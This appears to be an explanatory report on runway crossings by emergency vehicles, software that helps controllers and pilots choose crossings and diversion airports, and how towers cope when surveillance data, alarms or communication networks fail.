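
A convoy that reaches the runway at a random moment waits an average of 11 seconds when arrivals are 180 seconds apart and about 20 seconds when they are 97 seconds apart. The longest wait is 63 seconds in both cases. A departure between two arrivals would leave less time to cross, so the controller may have to hold departures as well.

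When arrivals are 60 seconds apart, no gap is long enough for a seven-vehicle convoy to cross, so holding the convoy doesn't help. The controller could split it and send one truck across first. This fits the US response test, which gives the other vehicles an extra minute. But a driver at the back could assume that the first truck's clearance covers everyone, so the controller would have to name the vehicles that must hold.

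Otherwise, someone has to make a gap by sending an arrival around. This works best when the aircraft is still several miles away and can turn off before it reaches the runway. Removing one arrival from a stream of aircraft spaced 60 seconds apart leaves a 120-second gap, with 57 seconds in which the controller can clear all seven vehicles.

A late go-around doesn't let the convoy cross much sooner, because the jet still flies along the runway. For departures, the FAA normally requires vehicles to stay behind the line until the aircraft has turned away or passed the crossing point, whatever its height. The same caution makes sense for a jet that has just abandoned its landing. If the controller had ordered a go-around at 23:37:04, the convoy would have had to wait about as long as for the landing. A late go-around is an emergency measure for when a vehicle is already on the runway or can't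 stop in time.

Go-arounds carry some risk because the aircraft climbs into airspace that others may be using. On 7 October 2026, a Delta Connection jet approaching LaGuardia went around when a business jet took off from an intersecting runway, reportedly without clearance. According to AVweb, the two came within about 1,000 feet of each other, and the Delta flight later landed safely. The go-around resolved the conflict, but the incident shows why a controller wouldn't want to order one merely to save a convoy a short wait.

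A road around the runway is safer than either option because it needs no gap in the traffic. ICAO advises airports to build emergency access roads where the terrain allows, strong enough for the heaviest fire vehicles and usable in all weathers. The roads should preferably be wide enough for two-way traffic, with edge markers about every 10 metres where snow could hide the road.

The road is a longer route, and in the earlier example it took 55 seconds more than crossing without a wait. With arrivals 180 seconds apart, a convoy would have to wait more than 55 seconds to cross only about 4 percent of the time, so crossing is much faster on average. The road is a good choice when the tower isn't answering, when arrivals are very close together, or when the emergency isn't urgent. An airport can also reduce the need to cross by keeping fire trucks on both sides of the runway.

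The best time to plan the crossing is when the alarm sounds, before the vehicles reach the runway. At LaGuardia, the United crew declared the emergency at 23:31:42, and the convoy left the station area almost four minutes later. Software that predicted the convoy's route could have shown the controller that the vehicles would need to cross runway 4. The tower could then have asked the radar controllers for a wider gap between arrivals, which is much easier than finding one when seven vehicles are already waiting.

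### What the controller should see and approve

The controller should approve the route and the runway crossing separately. If the controller accepts a route when the fire trucks leave the station, the software shouldn't treat this as permission to cross the runway a minute later. The trucks should drive to the hold-short line and wait for a spoken clearance.

While the vehicles wait to cross, the display might read "Truck 1 and 6 vehicles at D: hold for Jazz 646". Once the jet has passed, it could change to "gap open" and count down the seconds left to give the clearance. It shouldn't suggest the crossing any earlier, because US controllers aren't allowed to tell a driver to cross behind a landing aircraft, and a controller in a hurry might read the suggestion aloud as soon as it appeared.

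The number of vehicles should come from the fire station as well as from the sensors. A planner that relied on LaGuardia's surveillance display would have counted two vehicles instead of seven and calculated a crossing time of 25 seconds instead of 40. If a dispatcher had entered seven, the software could have shown that five were missing from the display. The crew would have to correct the number if a vehicle joined or dropped out.

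The spoken clearance should also state how many vehicles are in the convoy. "Truck 1 and company" could mean two vehicles or ten. With "Truck 1 and six vehicles", the controller could judge how long the crossing will take. The last vehicle could report when it is off the runway, and until it does, the display should show the runway as occupied.

A convoy also needs a rule for when the runway entrance lights come on while it is crossing. Vehicles already past the hold-short line should continue off the runway, and those behind it should stop, even though the controller cleared the whole group. The stopped vehicles should need a new clearance, because the first one relied on a gap in traffic that has closed.

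Drivers could send crossing requests as text messages. At LaGuardia, 57 seconds passed between the tool truck's blocked call and the controller's question. A button in the truck that put "7 vehicles, runway 4 at D" on the controller's display would have shown the request while the radio was busy. A controller handling two frequencies might still miss the message.

Giving the fire service its own frequency also reduces traffic on the tower's radio channel. ICAO notes this benefit for busy airports and leaves the choice to each airport. However, pilots and fire crews on separate frequencies can't hear each other's clearances. At LaGuardia they shared a frequency, so the jet's pilots at least had a chance to hear the convoy receive permission to cross. A text request also reduces radio traffic, and both groups can still hear the clearance if the controller speaks it on a shared frequency.

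ASTAIR lets controllers play the planned traffic forward, with faint copies of the aircraft showing where each would have been under the previous plan. It can also quickly calculate routes for one aircraft, ignoring other traffic, before taking longer to find routes that avoid every conflict. In a rescue, the first routes could appear as soon as the alarm sounds. Playing the traffic forward would take too long when a jet is a minute away, but a supervisor could use it to prepare for the convoy's crossing.

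Controllers also need to be able to change the plan. At Schiphol, they deviate from the standard procedures for pushing aircraft back from their stands 20 to 30 percent of the time to improve traffic flow. In an emergency, they may know that a taxiway is blocked or that a fire crew is new to the airport. ASTAIR lets them close a taxiway segment or choose a point that a route must pass through, and then recalculates the other routes.

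There is very little evidence on how any of this would work with rescue vehicles. Von der Burg and Sharpanskykh consulted staff from three large airports, but they demonstrated the planner with an imaginary controller. They left trials with real controllers for future work, along with sending emergency teams to a stopped aircraft and rerouting traffic around it. They also assume that the software works reliably and receives the position of everything that moves, which was not the case at LaGuardia. The German prototype for ground control at Hamburg leaves out vehicles.

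Airports could at least replace the assumed convoy times with measured ones. ICAO's *Annex 14* (2018), the international standard for airports, requires a full-scale emergency exercise at least every two years, or every three if the airport tests parts of its plan in between. During these exercises, staff could time how long the leader takes to start and how long the last vehicle takes to clear the runway, and measure how far apart the vehicles drive. They could do this at night and in rain as well as in good conditions.

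## How can software help an aircraft in distress reach a runway?

An aircraft that gets into trouble at cruising height may have hundreds of runways within range. Software can sort through them in seconds, but the crew still has to choose one, and controllers have to clear the way to it.

### What changes when a crew declares an emergency

Pilots should start their first call with "Mayday" if they are in serious danger, or "Pan-Pan" if the problem is urgent but less serious. Even if a pilot says neither, *Chapter 10. Emergencies* in the FAA's rulebook for controllers requires a controller who believes there is an emergency to handle it as one. Emergencies vary too much for a fixed procedure, so the FAA tells controllers to give as much help as possible and use their judgement.

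According to *Fuel Emergencies*, a guide for controllers, pilots must declare "Mayday fuel" if they would land at the nearest safe airport with less than their planned final reserve. For example, if the reserve is 30 minutes of flying, a crew with 50 minutes of fuel that is 25 minutes from that airport would land with only 25 minutes left. The crew would have to declare an emergency and could expect priority.

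The controller first needs to know which aircraft is in trouble, what is wrong and what the pilot wants to do. Other details, such as altitude, how long the fuel will last and what weather the pilot has met, can wait until help is under way, according to *10-2-1. Information Requirements*, a copy of another part of the rulebook.

A controller gives an aircraft priority mostly by turning other aircraft out of its way and holding departures. The controller also warns the destination airport, where fire crews need time to get into position. Whoever is talking to the aircraft coordinates the other people helping it, and should hand over that job only if another facility could do it better.

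The pilot decides where to land. In an emergency, the pilot in command can deviate from any rule or instruction as far as safety requires, according to Flying's *Declaring the Big E*. The FAA tells controllers to give help that fits the pilot's requests, although they may recommend something else. A controller with software that ranked runways could pass on its advice but couldn't insist that the pilot follow it.

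### Who knows what

The pilot knows how the aircraft is handling, how thick the smoke is or how ill a passenger has become. The airline's dispatcher, who plans flights and follows them from an operations centre, has weather reports for the whole region and knows where the airline has staff and mechanics. The controller knows where the other traffic is, which runways are open and what is standing on them.

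A crew, dispatcher or controller deciding alone could choose badly because each may lack information the others have. Suppose a crew with smoke in the cabin picks the nearest airport. The dispatcher may know that fog is forming there, and the controller may know that workers have closed half of the runway. Planning software can bring much of this information together, but only if somebody has connected it to the right sources.

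### How NASA's planner works

NASA first built the Emergency Landing Planner, a cockpit aid for damaged aircraft. From 2013 it developed the planner into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), which runs at a ground station and also handles bad weather, medical emergencies and less critical failures. This history comes from slides by Brandt, Russell and colleagues, *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*.

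The ACFP starts with the aircraft's position, the state of its equipment and the speeds, heights and turns it can still manage. It adds terrain, storms, icing, turbulence and the weather at each airport. For each runway, it factors in the length, width, surface, crosswind, available approaches and the number of people living under the approach path. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a version that evaluated runways within 200 nautical miles.

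The list excludes runways beyond that range. For each remaining runway, the planner also has to find a route that avoids terrain, dangerous weather and special-use airspace. A poor runway can stay on the list, marked as high risk, because it may be the best one available.

*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, explains how the original planner finds routes. The planner generates 1,000 points in the surrounding airspace and connects each to its 100 nearest neighbours, which gives 100,000 segments. It estimates the chance that the aircraft would get through each segment safely, then searches for the least risky route to a landing. The whole calculation takes less than six seconds, so the crew can repeat it as the aircraft moves or the weather changes.

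To see how the risks combine, suppose an aircraft has a 99 percent chance of getting through the flight to an airport, 95 percent for the approach and 90 percent for the landing. If these chances are independent, the overall chance is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.85, or 85 percent.

If a crosswind cuts the chance of a successful landing to 50 percent, the overall chance of success falls to 47 percent, even if the rest of the flight is easy.

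*Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015) reports that the original planner ranked runways by expected loss of life, including people on the ground. The ACFP also weighs practical matters such as fuel and medical care. In the paper that accompanies the slides, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe 13 "plays", each with preset weights for one type of event. In their medical example, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver, although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could change the weights and run the search again.

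The cockpit version had room to give reasons only as two-letter codes, such as RL for a problem with runway length, but the ground station shows a table of the factors and their weights. Pilots found the planner's numerical scores misleading, so the designers replaced them with words and ordinary units such as miles.

### An example with three airports

Suppose an airliner can reach three airports. This table gives each one a score out of 10 for each factor, in brackets:

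| Airport | Flying time | Runway length | Weather | Fire cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 minutes (10) | 6,000 feet (4) | Low cloud (5) | One truck (3) |
| B | 16 minutes (6) | 8,000 feet (7) | Clear (9) | Three trucks (8) |
| C | 25 minutes (2) | 12,000 feet (10) | Crosswind (6) | Five trucks (10) |

The software multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. (This is a simple illustration, not NASA's formula.) If the brakes are weak, a long runway matters most. If there is smoke in the cabin, time does. The last row averages the two sets of weights, as a cautious operator might do before knowing what is wrong:

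| Problem | Weights for time, runway, weather and fire cover | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak brakes | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 4.5 | 7.6 | **8.4** |
| Smoke | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | **8.2** | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Not yet known | 0.4, 0.25, 0.15, 0.2 | 6.4 | **7.1** | 6.2 |

The smoke completely reverses the order for weak brakes, and each airport comes first once, although nothing about the airports has changed.

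Adding up scores can rank an unusable airport highly, a problem that multiplying probabilities avoids. Suppose the crosswind at C is more than the aircraft can handle, so C's weather score is 0. If the aircraft has weak brakes, C still scores 7.2 and comes second, because its long runway and five fire trucks make up for a landing that would probably fail. Software that adds scores should therefore remove unusable airports before ranking the rest.

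### What happened when people used it

NASA's experiments tested the planner with pilots in a cockpit and with pilots and dispatchers acting as ground operators. None of the participants were tower controllers, so the results don't show how well someone could use the planner while also managing a runway.

Meuleau and colleagues put five crews of airline pilots in a full-motion simulator for two days each. Soon after each flight began, the simulated aircraft suffered damage to its wing or tail. The crews had the full planner, a ranking without routes, or a plain list of nearby airports grouped by runway length. In mild weather, the planner made no measurable difference, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and easy to find. In bad weather, crews generally decided faster with the planner. In a few difficult cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the plain list and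 4 to 5 minutes with the planner. However, the study was small, and the crews got to know the scenarios and seemed tired by the second afternoon.

Several crews rejected the planner's advice and chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which it had ranked low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind. Almost all of them crashed. Crews who took the top-ranked option, a 7,000-foot runway with good visibility and a strong headwind, generally landed safely. A headwind lowers the aircraft's speed over the ground. If a damaged aircraft has to land at an airspeed of 170 knots, a 20-knot headwind reduces the energy its brakes must absorb by about 22 percent.

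Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, suggest that those crews might have chosen differently if the display had made the risk clearer. In their own desktop study of 12 pilots, trust in the planner depended on how much it explained. Dao and colleagues also found a demand for reasons. Their 35 pilots did not understand why the planner had put an airport first in 27 percent of trials. (The procedure required them to pick that airport in the end, so the study can't show whether they would have followed the advice.)

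Sadler and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to find runways for six aircraft at a time under time pressure. The planning software showed a recommendation alone, a recommendation with the chance of landing on the first attempt, or both of these with its reasons. With the recommendation alone, pilots looked into other airports for about three-quarters of the aircraft. When the software also showed the chance of landing, they did so for 37 to 38 percent of aircraft if the chance was good and 76 to 78 percent if it was poor. Adding the reasons made almost no difference to how much they checked, but pilots trusted the software most when it gave reasons.

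Pilots accepted 79 to 95 percent of the planner's recommendations for low-risk aircraft and 73 to 86 percent for high-risk ones. They spent their time on the riskiest cases, which is sensible if the estimates are right. But the planner's first choice was always the best available by its own calculation, so the experiment can't show whether pilots would have caught a bad recommendation.

The four dispatchers and two pilots in Brandt and colleagues' test liked being able to change the weights. They followed up to 30 aircraft and made about six diversions in each 50-minute session. With the adjustable weights, the table of reasons and an electronic checklist, their average confidence in their choices rose from 6.3 to 7.8 on a nine-point scale. The published ratings don't show whether the choices were better.

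Software may help more if it supports pilots before an emergency than if it only lists airports during one. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested a different diversion aid with 32 professional pilots. One version recommended up to three airports after something went wrong. Another made no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. With these continuous hints, pilots thought more about factors the software didn't cover, and they decided faster when they had both the hints and the recommendations. A tower could similarly keep a list of which nearby runways are open, so that a controller already has this information when a crew asks.

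### What a ranked list can hide

The list may leave out the most important option. Suppose a fourth airport is five minutes away, but the software has removed it because its 4,000-foot runway is too short. If the smoke turns out to be a spreading fire, running off the end of that runway at low speed may be better than staying in the air for another four minutes. The original NASA planner also left out fields, roads and water, so it could not have suggested the Hudson River, where a US Airways crew landed in 2009 after losing thrust in both engines. A display could list the rejected options separately, with the reason each was rejected.

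A list of airports also presupposes that the aircraft should divert. The crew may instead be able to continue, or to circle while working through a checklist. Brandt, Russell and colleagues acknowledged that airlines hate diversions and that the planner needed to help avoid them.

A ranked list doesn't show how close the options are. In the last row of the example, A and C are nearly equal, but a reader couldn't tell that from the order B, A, C. A ranking can also hide a moral judgement. If the planner includes the risk to people on the ground, it may choose a runway that is slightly riskier for the passengers to keep a damaged aircraft away from a city. The pilot should be able to see that trade-off, because the pilot has to answer for the decision.

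The order can go out of date while the crew is discussing it. In one of Meuleau and colleagues' simulator runs, the planner's first route began with a right turn, but by the time the crew decided, the damaged aircraft could no longer practically make that turn. The planner did not account for the damage getting worse, and often the pilots didn't either, flying long distances in badly damaged aircraft. During the study, a real UPS cargo aircraft with a fire on board crashed in Dubai after its crew chose to return there instead of landing somewhere closer.

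The ACFP's main factors also leave out other traffic and vehicles on the runway. The controller has that information, but in Brandt and colleagues' design the pilot asks for the controller's approval only after agreeing on an airport with the ground operator. It would be better for the software to send its top two or three options to the controller immediately, so that the controller can rule out a blocked runway before the crew commits to it.

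### When the aircraft chooses the runway

Emergency automatic landing systems choose the airport themselves. The best known, Garmin Autoland, is for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself, for example if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops responding. It then flies the aircraft to the chosen airport and lands it.

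Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland started automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely. Over the radio, it announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, although both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. They left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed.

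More than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland, but this is still its only recorded real-world activation, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). The activation shows that the system can work outside a test flight. But two capable pilots were ready to take over, and one success is very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

An automatic landing differs from other emergencies because the controller may have nobody to talk to. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020) says the aircraft may transmit its call sign, position, chosen airport and runway, and the time until landing. The controller must treat this as a declared emergency and may get no reply. Calling the aircraft is still worthwhile, since the Colorado pilots could disconnect the system at any moment.

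The controller has to move other traffic quickly because Autoland normally flies straight for 25 seconds after starting, then turns and descends on its own route. It may also broadcast its plans on the emergency frequency, which controllers in many places don't monitor, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international controllers' federation, IFATCA.

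Next, the controller must make sure that the runway is usable. IFATCA lists runway availability among the things Autoland considers, but the FAA's notice warned that these systems ignore runway closures, construction and equipment. Until a manufacturer shows otherwise, controllers should assume that the aircraft could hit a vehicle on the runway. They also can't count on ordering a go-around, the usual last resort, because there may be nobody listening. Every vehicle, including the fire trucks sent to help, should stay behind the hold-short line until the aircraft has stopped. The system then shuts down the engines, so the aircraft may block the runway until somebody tows it away.

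There is still no agreement on how early to close the runway to other traffic. In a European project on airliners whose only pilot is incapacitated, the German air traffic service DFS simulated stopping other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles out, while the Spanish research centre CRIDA suggested 50. At an average of 200 knots, the aircraft would cover those distances in 7.5 and 15 minutes. With an arrival every two minutes, the longer closure would displace seven or eight aircraft instead of about four, and some of the displaced aircraft might be short of fuel.

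Tower software could read the runway and landing time from the aircraft's message, mark the runway as reserved and warn if anything enters it. This would be easier if all manufacturers used the same message, but ICAO has no standard for these systems yet. IFATCA wants a standard and training, and argues that until then controllers shouldn't be held accountable if an automatic landing brings two aircraft too close together.

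## What should happen when the data or the software fail?

Runway alarms, route planners and lists of diversion airports depend on sensors, computers and communication lines, which sometimes fail. A failure usually causes delay if the controller notices it at once, but if nobody notices it, the controller can end up clearing a truck into the path of a jet.

### Four kinds of failure

A single fault, such as a broken cable, can look quite different on the screen depending on how the system responds to it:

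| What the controller sees | Possible cause | How the controller could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A dark screen | The power or the display computer has failed | Immediately |
| A frozen picture | New data have stopped arriving | Moving aircraft stop on the screen |
| A picture with an object missing | A truck has no transmitter and the radar has lost it | By looking outside or hearing a radio call |
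| A plausible but false picture | A position is wrong or several seconds old | By comparing it with an independent source |

A blank screen removes the most information, but it is the easiest failure to handle because everyone in the tower knows about it. The controller can immediately go back to looking out of the window and using the radio.

A frozen display is hard to notice because many things on an airfield are standing still. A truck waiting at the hold-short line looks the same on a live display and a frozen one. An on-screen clock can reveal the failure only if incoming sensor data drive it, because a clock driven by the display's own computer will keep running after the data stop.

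When an object is missing from the display, as most of the fire convoy was at LaGuardia, the controller sees no symbol that would prompt a question about it. A wrong position can be worse, because a controller who sees a truck displayed behind the line has a reason not to check whether it is on the runway.

Designers can make silent failures visible, for example by blanking the display when its data stop. The "unknown" marking described earlier is usually a better choice, because blanking also removes information that is still correct, and at night a partial picture may be better than none. The software should blank the whole screen only when it can't identify which parts are wrong.

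### Why silence doesn't mean that the runway is safe

An alarm may be silent because there is no conflict, or because the sensors missed a truck, the rules excluded its track, the alerting program crashed or somebody switched the alarm off. The National Research Council described an example of the last cause in TCAS, the cockpit collision-avoidance system. Pilots landing beside another aircraft on a parallel approach had to deactivate some TCAS alerts to prevent false alarms, which could leave them without a warning in other encounters.

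Controllers can't easily tell from experience that an alarm has stopped working. At the imaginary airport with 1.3 needless alerts a day, if the alerts come at random, a working system has a 27 percent chance of producing none on a given day, but only a 2 percent chance of producing none for three days. After three silent days, staff would have good reason to suspect a fault. If the designers cut needless alerts to a tenth of that rate, staff would need 30 silent days to have equally good reason.

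A better alarm needs more deliberate testing. The tower could feed it a simulated conflict every day and clearly label the result as a test. Even after a successful test, controllers still have to check the runway and shouldn't treat the alarm's silence as a reason to grant a crossing.

### What five seconds of delay can hide

An aircraft at 130 knots travels about 67 metres a second. If its displayed position is 5 seconds old, the aircraft has moved

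67 × 5 = 335 metres.

Suppose this aircraft appears on the display 1,000 metres, or about 15 seconds, from the point where the maintenance truck would cross. The truck in the earlier example entered the runway after 6 seconds and cleared it after 11.5, so the controller would expect it to be clear more than 3 seconds before the aircraft arrived. That margin is already poor, but the aircraft is actually only 665 metres away. It will reach the crossing point after 10 seconds, while the truck is still on the runway.

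If every position report were 5 seconds late, the aircraft would still move smoothly along the approach on the screen, and nothing would look wrong. Software can detect the delay if each sensor timestamps its measurements and all the clocks agree. If the central computer instead timestamps reports when they arrive, a report that spent 5 seconds in a congested network will look new.

### Checks inside the system

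The simplest health check is a regular message from each part of the system. If the tracking program sends one every second, the display can show a fault after three fail to arrive. These messages confirm that the program is running, but it can still produce wrong positions.

An airport can also check positions by fixing a transponder to a post at a precisely surveyed point. If the display shows the transponder more than, say, 10 metres from the post, the software should warn the controller. A fixed metal reflector can provide a similar check on the radar. Neither check would reveal that the radar had lost a truck elsewhere on the airfield.

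Staff can find gaps in coverage by driving a test vehicle along every taxiway and runway, once with its transmitter on and once with it off. They need both runs because an area with good coverage of vehicles with transmitters may have no coverage of those without. The display can then mark the gaps permanently. Staff should repeat the test after construction and in heavy rain, since new buildings and bad weather can create gaps.

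### When the backup fails too

Independent sensors and spare communication lines should keep information flowing when one part fails. The recent American outages show that backups can fail too. The outages affected the radar facilities and regional centres that handle aircraft away from airports, so they are only indirect evidence about towers.

In 2025, controllers in Philadelphia directed traffic around Newark using radar data that a system in New York processed and sent over telecommunication lines. On 28 April they lost radar and radio contact for 90 seconds because of a burnt copper wire, according to AINonline (2025). A second outage of about 90 seconds followed at 3:55 a.m. on 9 May, when both the primary and backup equipment failed. An airliner at 250 knots covers more than 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds. CBN's *New Details About Newark Airport Snafus* reports that an FAA official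 told Congress the second line "did not kick in" after the first failed.

The effects lasted much longer than the outages. Some controllers took time off to recover from the stress, and the FAA (2025) said it could not quickly replace them. On 20 May it limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway construction, and 34 of each at other times. The FAA blamed the delays on construction and short staffing as well as equipment. It also began adding three lines, replacing copper with fibre and setting up a radar processing hub in Philadelphia.

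Philadelphia lost its lines again on 21 September 2026, this time for hours. When the primary line failed and the system tried to switch to the backup, workers discovered that a railway construction crew had cut it. No commercial flights landed at Newark from about 9:40 a.m. to 5:20 p.m., and airlines cancelled more than 600 flights there, according to Boston 25 News' *New York airport operations resume after disruptions across US Northeast*.

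According to FAA administrator Bryan Bedford, the failure of 13 November 2026 began when a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was installing a router without knowing that the main fibre line had a fault. The technician forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line, as FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports. Instability reached 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. The network stabilised after the contractor, L3Harris, blocked El Dorado and a second site in Texas, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA says the stop did not directly cause all of them.

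The companies involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Cisco, which made the routers that the messages overwhelmed, says L3Harris put the other company's routers in unsuitable places, and that its slow detection of the problem made the disruption longer. Cisco has an obvious interest in that explanation, but slow detection has been a problem before. In a similar outage in 2009, the system meant to alert engineers to overloaded routers had itself failed, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. (The FAA's AI routing adviser had gone nationwide three days before the November failure, but officials say it played no part, iAfrica reports.)

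A backup is much more useful if staff know that it works. Suppose a backup line breaks once a year on average, at a random time, and nobody notices until the next test. With monthly tests, it stays broken for about 15 days on average, so there is roughly a 4 percent chance that it won't work when the main line fails. With hourly automatic tests, the chance falls to about 0.006 percent. But testing won't prevent one digger from cutting both lines if they run through the same trench.

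### Interference with satellite navigation

Vehicle transmitters and ADS-B, the system in which aircraft broadcast their positions, depend on satellite navigation. The satellite signals are very weak at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can disrupt them. Jamming drowns out the signals so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that make the receiver calculate a wrong position.

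Jamming is usually easier to detect than spoofing because positions disappear or become out of date, and ADS-B messages include a measure of their own accuracy that the software can check. A spoofed receiver may report a wrong position as accurate. A single spoofing transmitter tends to give every receiver it affects the same position, so several trucks could appear in the same place, which is easy to notice. If it affects only one truck, the error may look like ordinary driving.

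Comparing the broadcast position with multilateration can expose a false one. Suppose the typical error is 3 metres for the broadcast position and 4 metres for multilateration. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two is

√(3² + 4²) = 5 metres.

If a truck's satellite position and its multilateration position are 40 metres apart, ordinary error is very unlikely to be the cause. The software should then show the truck's position as doubtful and treat the runway as occupied if either position is on it. Satellite interference can also weaken this check, because some multilateration systems use satellite signals to synchronise their receivers' clocks. An airport that expects interference needs another time source for those receivers.

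Surface radar can locate a vehicle without satellite navigation, so it is a stronger check on the vehicle's position. Where a tower's surface display relies on ADS-B alone, controllers can check a vehicle's position only by looking out the window or using the radio. If several positions on the display jump or disappear together, controllers should stop using it for crossings until technicians find the cause.

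False messages are a related danger. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that attackers could send aircraft false information, including about clearances. It found that two systems for sending text to aircraft lacked protections such as encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *Which US airports are hit by ground stops today?*. Any tower that adopts text messages for crossing requests should therefore be able to verify the sender.

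### Reducing traffic before going back to manual work

In November, controllers had only intermittent radar and radio contact. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called this a risk officials were unwilling to tolerate, according to the L.A. Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026). Stopping departures was sensible, because an aircraft at the gate doesn't need radar or a working radio channel. Controllers then had to handle only the 3,500 or so aircraft already in the air, which landed safely using established procedures.

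A tower can apply the same principle on a smaller scale. When the display or the alarm fails, someone should say so aloud, because a controller looking out of the window may not notice. The local controller then holds departures and vehicles at the line and asks the radar controllers for wider gaps between arrivals. Next, the controllers work out what is on the runway by looking, calling each vehicle and checking their written records. If they can't confirm that the runway is clear, the next arrival has to go around. Once they have their own reliable picture of the runway, they can resume crossings at a slower rate.

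Fallback procedures require a working radio. A backup radio should have its own battery and antenna, and its signal shouldn't depend on the network that has failed. If every radio fails, controllers can use a signal lamp. Steady green means a vehicle may cross, steady red means it must stop, and flashing red means it must leave the runway. Controllers can signal only one driver or pilot at a time with the lamp, and it is of little use in fog.

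Slowing arrivals takes time. Suppose a tower handles 30 arrivals an hour with a decision aid but only 20 without it, and radar controllers need 20 minutes to reduce the traffic. If the aid fails, 10 aircraft arrive in those 20 minutes but the tower can handle only six or seven, so three or four must circle or go elsewhere. If the tower had been accepting 24 arrivals an hour, eight would have arrived and only one or two would have had to wait.

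When the picture comes back, controllers should first compare it with aircraft and vehicles whose positions they know, then return traffic to the normal rate in steps. After a telecommunications problem in Philadelphia on 11 May 2025, the FAA briefly kept Newark's traffic slow while it checked that the backups were working.

### Who is there when the aid stops?

A tower can have good rules for manual work but too few people to follow them. Suppose a tower needs five controllers without an aid and four with it. Managers who schedule four save one salary per shift. But when the aid fails, those four must do the work of five when they know least about the traffic, and their skills may have faded.

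Controllers are hard to replace quickly, as Newark's recent history shows. In 2024, the FAA moved control of Newark's airspace from Long Island to Philadelphia, partly because Long Island was short of staff. Twelve controllers transferred, but six had retired or left Philadelphia by October 2025. According to an inspector general's audit described in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* (Brodsky, 2026), the Philadelphia facility is now almost 50 percent below its staffing target, and the FAA has had to limit flights around Newark as a result. The audit also found that telecommunications outages at Philadelphia had risen 28 percent since the move, although it did not clearly link the transfers to the 2025 blackouts.

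Keeping a fifth controller in position all day would be expensive if the aid fails only once or twice a year, and the controller might have little to do. The tower could instead keep someone in the building, such as a colleague on a break or doing office work, who can reach a position within a few minutes. Managers could also cap traffic at a level that four people can handle without the aid. The cap gives up some of the extra capacity the aid was meant to provide, but it is the only one of these options that works as soon as the aid fails.

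When a display fails, a colleague can watch the runway, keep the written record and call the vehicles, but one local controller normally still has to decide who uses a given runway. A tower with two controllers late at night may have nobody free for these tasks, so its rule for a failed display should be stricter and ban crossings while an aircraft is on approach, except to save lives.

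## What evidence is needed before controllers rely on such a system?

Controllers can prepare for software failures only if they know what kinds to expect and roughly how often. Manufacturers and air traffic services set this out in a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use matters because a tool that is safe for one maintenance truck on a quiet morning may not be safe for seven fire trucks at night.

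### From a hazard to a tolerable rate

Suppose a manufacturer offers a control tower a tool that advises the local controller whether a vehicle may cross a runway. The tool shows "cross" or "hold" beside the vehicle's call sign, and the controller gives the clearance by voice. EASA (2026), in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, suggests asking early on what task a system supports, which decisions it may influence, what its limits are and what it should not be used for. The manufacturer might answer that the tool covers two named crossing points and convoys of up to seven vehicles, all with working transmitters.

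The next step is to list what could go wrong:

| Hazard | Worst likely result | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| "Cross" when the vehicle can't clear the runway in time | An airliner hits the vehicle | Catastrophic |
| "Cross" beside the wrong vehicle | The same | Catastrophic |
| "Hold" when crossing is safe | A short delay | Minor, but worse if fire crews are on their way to a fire |
| No advice | The controller works without the tool | Minor, if the controller notices and the fallback procedures work |

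The tolerable rate of failures depends on their severity. For illustration, suppose 100 airports each use the tool for 100 crossings a day, and the regulator tolerates one collision caused by the tool per billion crossings. That rate would mean about one such collision every 270 years across all the airports.

Wrong advice to cross doesn't always cause a collision, so the tool can be wrong more often than that:

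tolerable rate of wrong advice = tolerable rate of collisions / (*a* × *b* × *c*)

*a* is the probability that the controller accepts the wrong advice, *b* is the probability that nobody else then stops the vehicle or the aircraft in time, and *c* is the probability that the two then collide. If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.2, their product is 0.01, and the tool may wrongly advise "cross" at most once in 10 million crossings.

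If the designers assume instead that controllers will accept only 5 percent of wrong advice, the limit loosens to one in a million. The looser limit gives designers a reason to make this assumption, but controllers who come to rely on a tool miss far more of its errors than those who keep checking for themselves.

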